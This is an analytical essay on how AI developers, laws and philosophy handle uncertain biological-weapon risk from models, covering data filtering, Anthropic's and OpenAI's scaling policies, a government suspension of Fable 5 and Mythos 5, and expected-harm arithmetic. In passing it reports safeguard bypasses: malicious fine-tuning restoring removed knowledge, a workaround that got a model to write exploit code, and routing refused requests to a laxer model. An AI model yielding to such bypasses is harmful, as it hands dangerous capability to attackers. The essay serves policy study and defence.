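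The framework from Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can go straight to open release if the risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Yellow models get restricted or staged release, and red ones are held back. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the only option left under the framework is for others to deal with the risk. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its safety framework that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped.

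Open-weight models tend to have weaker safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how 52 models from ten developers respond to dangerous biology requests. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the open-weight models were well below the top. Better refusals wouldn't stop a skilled attacker who has the weights, but they would take a developer little effort and might stop someone who never learns how to remove them.

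### Leaving the knowledge out

Ideally, an open-weight model would have a safeguard that fine-tuning can't remove. One candidate is filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to find suitable material and teach it to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered the data for some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read, and 300 million is roughly the length of two thousand books.) The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

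These were small models, however, and an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could train for much longer. Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious gap for the novice threshold, because much of the worry is that a model will find scattered public material and explain it to a novice.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models differed in other respects too, so the comparison is weak evidence about filtering, but it suggests that a developer has to remove the right material and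 that merely using less biology text may achieve very little. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers still don't know which training content produces which capabilities.

Specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, show a similar weakness. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers fine-tuned it on data from 110 of those viruses and recovered a modest ability to make predictions about one of them. Scale AI also reported that dangerous knowledge can persist inside biological models in a form that ordinary questions don't reveal. A developer that filters its data therefore still has to test the result by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did.

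Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences available in late 2026. The alternatives are weaker. Methods that try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge often only hide it. A newer approach confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public version, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

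A developer also has to filter the training data before it has any test results for the model, whereas Anthropic could add classifiers to Opus 4 after tests proved inconclusive. If the developer doesn't filter and tests of the finished model are inconclusive, it would have to train a new model from scratch on filtered data, which could cost far more than delaying the release.

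## Competitors, company commitments and the law

Almost every safeguard described so far burdens the company that adopts it. Classifiers annoy customers, vetting takes staff, and keeping a model's weights private drives away users who want to run it themselves. Several companies have promised to accept such burdens, but a company that makes such a promise usually also decides whether a model has triggered it, and can rewrite it later.

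A company faces more pressure to rewrite its commitments when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The cautious company gives up as much as before, but its caution protects the public less because an attacker can use the rival's model instead. This has already happened on a small scale. The developer of the covert platform that Anthropic found in 2026 arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer what Claude refused. Honest customers can also switch to a rival. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints on thezvi, Dario Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes try to win customers from Anthropic by advertising how much biology their models allow.

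### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In an early version quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety procedures.

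The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

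### The complaint about Opus 4

The first serious dispute over these commitments arose in May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards, and critics accused it of abandoning the promise.

One reply is that the precautionary classification broke no rule, because Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold and so had not "reached" ASL-3 in the sense of the promise. This is probably the correct reading of the wording, but it makes the precaution less valuable. A company could choose safeguards as if a model were dangerous, yet leave its status undetermined indefinitely and never have to meet the other duties that depend on it.

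A better reply is that the promise was no longer in force. Anthropic dropped it in March 2025, less than two months before the release, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so it made more sense to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a fair point about the policy's design, but the change also means that Anthropic kept to its rules partly by changing them shortly before they would have applied.

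Critics also objected to a change Anthropic made on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the novice threshold is about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one anyway. But a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic gave people grounds to doubt its reasons by relaxing the standard about a week before it had to meet it.

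### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3 separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The table shows the two lists for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
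| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Apply safeguards of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security against theft by states |

For known weapons, little changed in practice. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and expects, but does not guarantee, that it will also meet the industry standard. For novel weapons, the columns differ greatly because Anthropic's own plan does not include the stronger security. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but widened its biology safeguards anyway. Its policy would therefore apparently have required little more if it had decided that the model had crossed CB-2.

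Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with two narrower promises to delay. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist would not trigger either promise unless it also met that definition.

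Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay a release to do this. In April 2026, after readers asked, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, a freedom every other company also has.

The new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals in the report and describe what it did to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust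 must then approve the report. Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, the two executives could decide without them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Uncertain test results were one of the main reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would add its own safeguards, show its evidence to governments and competitors, and persuade them to act too. Instead, it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", and it gives biology as its example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which left it without a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. The long laboratory trial it supported did not settle the question.

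A company can restrain itself because of a doubt, but it will struggle to persuade a government to restrain everyone for the same reason. Anthropic's rule therefore worked for Anthropic but failed to get others to follow. The company adds that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards its old policy implied may be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

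Ambiguity alone does not explain why Anthropic gave up its promise, though. The bias towards caution was designed for ambiguous cases, and in 2025 it worked as intended. But Anthropic says it could adopt ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, while the next level might have meant stopping for a long time. A precautionary rule is easy to keep when the next set of safeguards is practical to adopt. When it isn't, the rule gives the company a reason to find that its model has not crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report this perverse incentive as one of the justifications for the change. The rule created the opposite incentive for Opus 4, when the company had the safeguards ready and could adopt them while still unsure.

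Anthropic's broader argument is that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. Anthropic said this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but it wanted to prepare for it.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

In the thezvi post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a question of trust. He says it abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

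Williams and Freund began with a similar reaction and ended up more favourable. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a report that concludes the risk is too high and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability.

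Their view improved mainly because they think the Risk Reports and the roadmap make Anthropic more open and help compensate for the lost promise. They also thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding, and they prefer a company that admits what it will not do. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

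Even a promise that a company might eventually break can influence it, which weakens the case for dropping this one as empty. Employees can cite the promise when arguing about a launch date, and executives have to explain themselves publicly if they ignore it. Anthropic itself credits the old policy with pushing it to build its biology classifiers. It changed the policy before any model had forced the choice, so it faced the embarrassment early, when no particular danger was at stake.

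The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's recent conduct that troubled him. Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility and answered with a list of things the company had done for safety at commercial cost, with the biology safeguards near the top. He wrote that the false alarms had been "very painful" but that Anthropic intended to keep the safeguards strict. The safeguards outlasted the promise to pause, which suggests that the written rule was not the company's only reason for keeping them. But if the other reason is that its present leaders believe in them, new leaders could weaken them.

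### OpenAI's provision for competitors

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a field if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

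These conditions, particularly the public announcement, are better than an unwritten exception, but two of them are weaker than they look. If a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards are more protective. And once a rival's model is freely available, each relaxation of OpenAI's safeguards may add little risk, but these small increases can add up, as they can with open-weight releases.

The requirement for rigorous confirmation is harder to meet. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it was. To use the exception, it would have to establish that another developer's model had reached that level, with the same inconclusive tests and less access to the model. OpenAI decides how strictly to read the requirement. A strict reading makes the exception difficult to use in biology, because nobody has proved that a model has reached that level. Under a looser reading,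 the open-weight models that RAND found comparable to frontier models might already be enough.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order took a leading AI model off the market, which no company commitment had done. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it under export control law to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

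The order was a response to a cybersecurity problem, though Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including some from competitors, could do the same. The administration considered the problem more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

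There is no good evidence that biology played a part in the directive. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* relays a report that the bypassed safeguards covered chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone got biological help from the model. Anthropic had announced the broad block on biology at launch, three days before the directive, so the directive did not cause it.

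The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that officials stopped requiring an export licence in return for security promises from Anthropic. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though with more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised to give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of the published terms specifically covers biology, though early access would presumably let the government test for biological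 risks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. No statute required such approval before the launch. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

The episode matters for biology because the government acted on a disputed finding and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), sent a letter with no details of its concern. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything, which is probably true given present safeguards. A company that cannot rule out a biological danger now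 has to consider that officials might act on the same doubt without having said beforehand how much doubt would justify intervening.

### What the law requires when the risk is uncertain

Statutes are more predictable than emergency orders, but they mostly let developers decide what to do when a risk cannot be ruled out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. The risks it covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, tests its models and chooses safeguards, but the law does not specify where a threshold should be or how sure a company must be that a model is below it. A developer could lawfully adopt Anthropic's old burden of proof or the opposite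 one. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 helps with uncertain test results in one way, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could be penalized for claiming to have ruled out a danger that its own tests left open, but not for admitting the doubt and releasing the model under its published rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies concerned.

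New York came closer to setting its own standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but the limit would at least have come from outside the company. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and, like California's law, requires a developer to publish its own rules and follow them.

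Laws of this kind make a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but only those in the document it uses to comply. Anthropic meets its legal duties largely through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep more ambitious aims in the Responsible Scaling Policy without making all of them legally binding. Calvin complains that the separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends the arrangement, like the rewrite, as a matter of flexibility. It is understandable, because a company that faced fines for missing its most ambitious goals would set easier ones. But it also lets a company weaken its legal duty by promising less in the compliance document.

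The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply, but the act binds them either way. Signatories must examine the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks for every model covered. They may go ahead only if they determine that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. This puts the burden of showing that the risk is acceptable on the developer, much as Anthropic's rule did. A signatory that could not tell whether a model was dangerous would have to show that its safeguards made the risk acceptable anyway, or hold the model back.

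Even so, the code contains no figure for acceptable risk or for the required confidence. Each developer writes its own criteria and has to justify them. In effect, the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, but how much proof is enough is argued case by case. Unlike in California, a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, can question the justification, and the act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

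American law may change again. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, and the draft has leaked. Calvin thinks some of its language is meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous releases, and that the bill would set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block one. In June, Amodei had publicly argued that the government should have the power to block such releases. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

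## The arguments for and against precaution

American and European laws on AI mostly leave each developer to decide how much protection a given level of doubt justifies. Environmental lawyers and philosophers have debated much the same question for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The principle has weak and strong versions, and an objection that defeats one may barely apply to another, so it matters which version developers follow.

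### From Rio to Wingspread

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. The principle doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a government can still reject a precaution it thinks costs too much.

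In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. According to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), by SEHN, the environmental network that convened the meeting, they wanted people to take precautions even without full scientific proof of cause and effect. Whoever proposed an activity would bear the burden of proof. The group also wanted an open, democratic process that included the people at risk and considered every alternative, including not going ahead.

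*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes the strong version of the precautionary principle as a duty to take serious measures "if we cannot rule out the possibility of serious harm", and AI developers now use almost the same words.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids all of them. If a company blocks biology questions because it can't rule out an attack, it also can't rule out that the block will delay a vaccine. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only part of the problem. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. An engineered epidemic is easier to picture than the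 unidentified patients who would have benefited from an earlier discovery.

Sunstein accepts that regulation can be justified without certainty, even when the risk is low, much as people buy insurance against unlikely losses. But he objects to counting the risks of an activity while ignoring the risks of regulating it.

### Two attempts at repair

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by restricting it to cases where it makes sense to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Always following maximin would rule out everyday risks such as crossing a road. But it looks reasonable under four conditions, which Steel lists in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and any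 alternative might end in catastrophe.

Steel complains that these conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that is certain to work, so Gardiner's cases give little guidance on what to do when precautions are expensive or unreliable. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, similarly worry that such a principle attracts people because it seems to spare them from weighing one risk against another. They argue that the measures needed in climate policy are neither cheap nor safe, and that an ambitious policy can backfire if it brings to power a government that will do nothing.

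Gardiner's search for a core rule may be a mistake. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of several different practices that can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. That description fits AI companies quite well, since a safety margin, an early warning level and a second layer of classifiers are all precautions, but none is simply a stronger version of another.

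Steel keeps a single principle but makes it adjustable. Each version specifies a precaution, how much evidence of danger triggers it and how serious the harm must be. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means it must be consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency favours the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. Nobody may use the comparison of burdens as an excuse for endless delay.

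Steel answers Sunstein with the consistency test, under which a version of the precautionary principle can't justify a precaution that it also recommends against. Suppose a regulator wants to ban a drug because nobody can rule out serious side effects. If nobody can rule out that patients will die without the drug either, the same version of the principle also recommends against the ban. The regulator would need a version that requires more evidence, or a milder precaution. Ignoring far-fetched dangers would not be enough, because the harm from the precaution may be just as plausible as the harm it is meant to prevent.

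### Which version developers follow

Anthropic's rule in 2025 went well beyond the Rio Declaration, because it required stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread Statement had proposed. But the Wingspread group wanted the proponent to persuade the public in an open process, while Anthropic had to persuade its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. The rule's default remedy was to add safeguards and release the model. If the safeguards fell short, the company would consider not going ahead.

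The decision about Opus 4 comes fairly close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. Nobody had reliable probabilities, a release under ordinary safeguards might have contributed to a catastrophe, and Anthropic says it could adopt ASL-3 without an unreasonable burden. But the decision clearly fails the condition that precaution be certain to work, because the safeguards could miss some misuse and attackers could turn to other models. For novel weapons, it also fails the condition about burden, since moving to the next level of security might have stopped Anthropic's work for a long time.

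Proportionality describes the practice best. A narrow classifier that blocks extended help with weapons probably passes the consistency test, because it is hard to see how it would cause a disaster of its own. The original block on Fable 5 is more doubtful. It covered almost all biology, so it might have slowed the response to a natural outbreak, and Anthropic could hardly rule that out if it couldn't rule out misuse. Anthropic later narrowed the block, which was in line with Steel's efficiency test, provided the narrower classifier catches as many dangerous requests.

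The phrase "cannot rule out" is also too weak to justify precautions by itself. Almost no danger can be ruled out completely, and most scholars of the precautionary principle agree that a danger must be realistic before it warrants action. Developers meet this condition better than their phrase suggests. Anthropic, for example, acted on Opus 4 after the model had improved on relevant tests and worried outside experts.

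### Expected harm

Sunstein's complaint about one-sided counting suggests putting both sides into one calculation. A developer that has decided to release a model should add safeguards when

p × H × e > C

Here p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, and H is the extra harm expected if it is over the threshold with only ordinary safeguards. Stronger safeguards would prevent a share e of that harm, and C is everything given up to have them, including research.

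The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

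Another scenario assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median risk estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies kept their weights closed and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These safeguards therefore lowered the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, not from 1.5%.

In the second scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, H would be 950 expected deaths a year. The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points, so e is about 0.895. Suppose a company sees a 30% chance that its model is over the threshold. Then

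0.3 × 950 × 0.895 ≈ 255

The safeguards would prevent about 255 expected deaths a year. If society would pay $10 million to prevent one death, the safeguards would be worth up to about $2.55 billion a year.

That result is less solid than it looks, because the survey covers AI as a whole, while a company is deciding about one model. The safeguards also include laws and industry-wide measures that no single developer controls. The table changes some of the assumptions but keeps the 30% chance and the $10 million. Its third row uses a later survey from the same institute, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

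| Assumption | Expected deaths prevented a year | Most the safeguards are worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| The model accounts for all the extra risk in the 2025 survey | 255 | $2.55 billion |
| The same, but an average epidemic kills a million people | 2,550 | $25.5 billion |
| AI adds only 0.4 points to the risk, as in the later survey's scenario of a fivefold uplift | 107 | $1.07 billion |
| The model accounts for a twentieth of the original extra risk, and its safeguards prevent half of that | 7 | $71 million |

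The highest figure is more than 350 times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is absurd. The second row matters a great deal because the survey counted any epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, and a small chance of one that killed tens of millions could outweigh everything else in H.

The scenario also matches developers' thresholds poorly. A model that enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus would be far over the novice threshold on most readings, and one barely over it would add much less risk.

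### How far to trust the forecasts

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched a top-performing group of virologists on the VCT. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters later that year, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups were different, and the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The second group may not have known that models had passed the test, or passing it may have mattered less than the first group supposed. Either way, the 1.5% is weak support for any particular release decision.

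The respondents also disagreed widely. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which safeguards against malicious users would mostly not prevent.

The estimates did change sensibly with the evidence. After learning that models had not helped novices finish the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical trial in which models raised the success rate fivefold, the median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate.

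When novices' success increased fivefold, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If only the risk from novices grew fivefold, novices must have accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, since 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. On this rough reading, the forecasters answered as if novices accounted for about a third of the original risk, with the rest coming from accidents and from people who already have the skill. Survey medians are weak evidence, but these suggest that a threshold about novices covers only part of the danger.

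### Why the burden of proof can depend on costs

For all its faults, the calculation helps to explain why a company might demand strong evidence of safety. Dividing both sides by H × e shows how likely the danger has to be before safeguards are worthwhile:

p > C ÷ (H × e)

With the original survey figures, the safeguards would be worth $8.5 billion a year if the model were certainly over the threshold. If they cost $500 million, a company should apply them whenever p, the probability that the model is over the threshold, is above about 6%, and keep ordinary safeguards only when it is at least 94% sure that the model is below it. Someone with no prior commitment to precaution could reach Anthropic's burden of proof this way, because leaving the safeguards off a model that needs them costs much more than applying them unnecessarily.

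According to the argument from inductive risk, which Steel discusses, how much evidence people should demand before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to accept it if it were false. A judgement that a model is "sufficiently" far below a threshold is therefore partly a judgement about acceptable harm, even when scientists make it. Critics reply that believing a claim is different from acting as if it were true. Developers could respect that distinction by publishing their estimate of the probability that a model is below the threshold separately from their decision about release, though few have.

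Buchak argues that reasonable people can give bad outcomes more weight than ordinary expected-value reasoning does. Ordinary expected-value reasoning treats a 1% chance of disaster as 1% as bad as a certain disaster. Buchak illustrates the more cautious approach with a simple rule that squares the probability of the better outcome. A 99% chance of avoiding disaster then counts as 0.99², or about 98%, so the 1% risk counts as about 2%. Under this rule, the company in the example should apply safeguards at a probability of about 3% instead of 6%.

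She also argues that someone who chooses for other people without knowing their attitude to risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The people an epidemic would kill haven't agreed to the gamble, which seems a good reason for a developer to lean towards safety. Unlike maximin, her approach gives some weight to good outcomes, so a large enough benefit to medicine could justify a small risk.

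### Acting before the evidence arrives

Supporters of precaution can argue that blocking too much is easier to correct than blocking too little. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch, but an epidemic cannot be undone. Critics can reply that the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment cannot be undone either. However, biologists complain when a model blocks too much, which lets the company limit the damage, whereas it may learn that it blocked too little only after an attack.

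Waiting for evidence also takes longer than it sounds. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030, but it did so more than five years earlier than they expected. A company that had planned its safeguards around that forecast would have been unprepared.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial's results were wrong in the opposite direction. Participants in the later survey expected far more novices to succeed with models than did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% when the actual result was about 5%. Specialists have underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and overestimated how much beginners would gain from the models. A developer that acts early on test scores will probably respond to some false alarms, while one that waits for a trial will get results for models that are already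 out of date.

A more modest argument for acting early is that it gives developers practice. Safeguards have faults that show up only in use. Anthropic, for example, took eleven months to notice that its classifiers were not running on its contractors' traffic. It was much better to find this out while models were probably of limited help to attackers. A sceptic could answer that a trial run on part of the traffic would give the same practice with less disruption to users. Years without an incident are also very weak evidence that a safeguard works if no capable attacker has tried to get past it.

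### The sceptical case

In 2024 it was reasonable to think that concern about AI and biological weapons went beyond the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the studies published by then. In one of the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell what the students might have found with a search engine.

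Later studies added that comparison. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, half of them biologists with doctorates. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

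That was a fair account of the few studies available, though a small study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that the effect is small. Since the later trials, the sceptics' original claim that models add nothing to a search engine no longer holds for work on a computer, although Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biological plans. But nobody has yet shown that models let novices finish the laboratory work.

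A second sceptical argument is that even with perfect advice from a model, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would then have to release the weapon successfully. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They want researchers to study the whole path from idea to attack, and to concentrate on AI built for biology instead of every general-purpose model.

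Either side can use the figure of 30,000. If so few people can do something so dangerous, a small change in who can do it matters a lot. If ten million other people had basic technical training and a model brought 1% of them up to the necessary level, the number of capable people would grow from 30,000 to 130,000. A sceptic can answer that these people would still need materials, and that having the skill doesn't mean they intend to use it.

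Anthropic expects would-be attackers at least to try using AI, noting that terrorist groups were quick to take up encrypted messaging, cryptocurrencies and social media. That is decent evidence that they will use AI, but making a weapon is much harder than using those tools, which worked for anyone who installed them. A more worrying possibility is that AI will help with obstacles that sceptics consider practical. Hailey Wingo of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre told Transformer that help with planning a release might be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon.

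Studying the whole path is good advice, but it can't settle a release decision because nobody can safely test the later stages and the study would take years. The specialised biological tools that Peppin and colleagues want to prioritise are mostly open-source and lack guardrails, according to Transformer. AI agents may soon operate several of these tools for users who couldn't do so themselves. If that happens, part of the risk from a general-purpose model will come from the access it gives ordinary people to specialised tools.

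### Lost research and other models

Any precaution that blocks the use of AI models in biology also hinders useful research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which suggested a possible route to new therapies. Most hypotheses fail, but the few that succeed can be very valuable.

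Suppose a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year. A safeguard that delayed it by ten days would lead to about 274 deaths, more than the 255 expected deaths a year that safeguards prevented in the original example. This is the best argument against broad blocks, and it is the kind of harm that Sunstein says people overlook.

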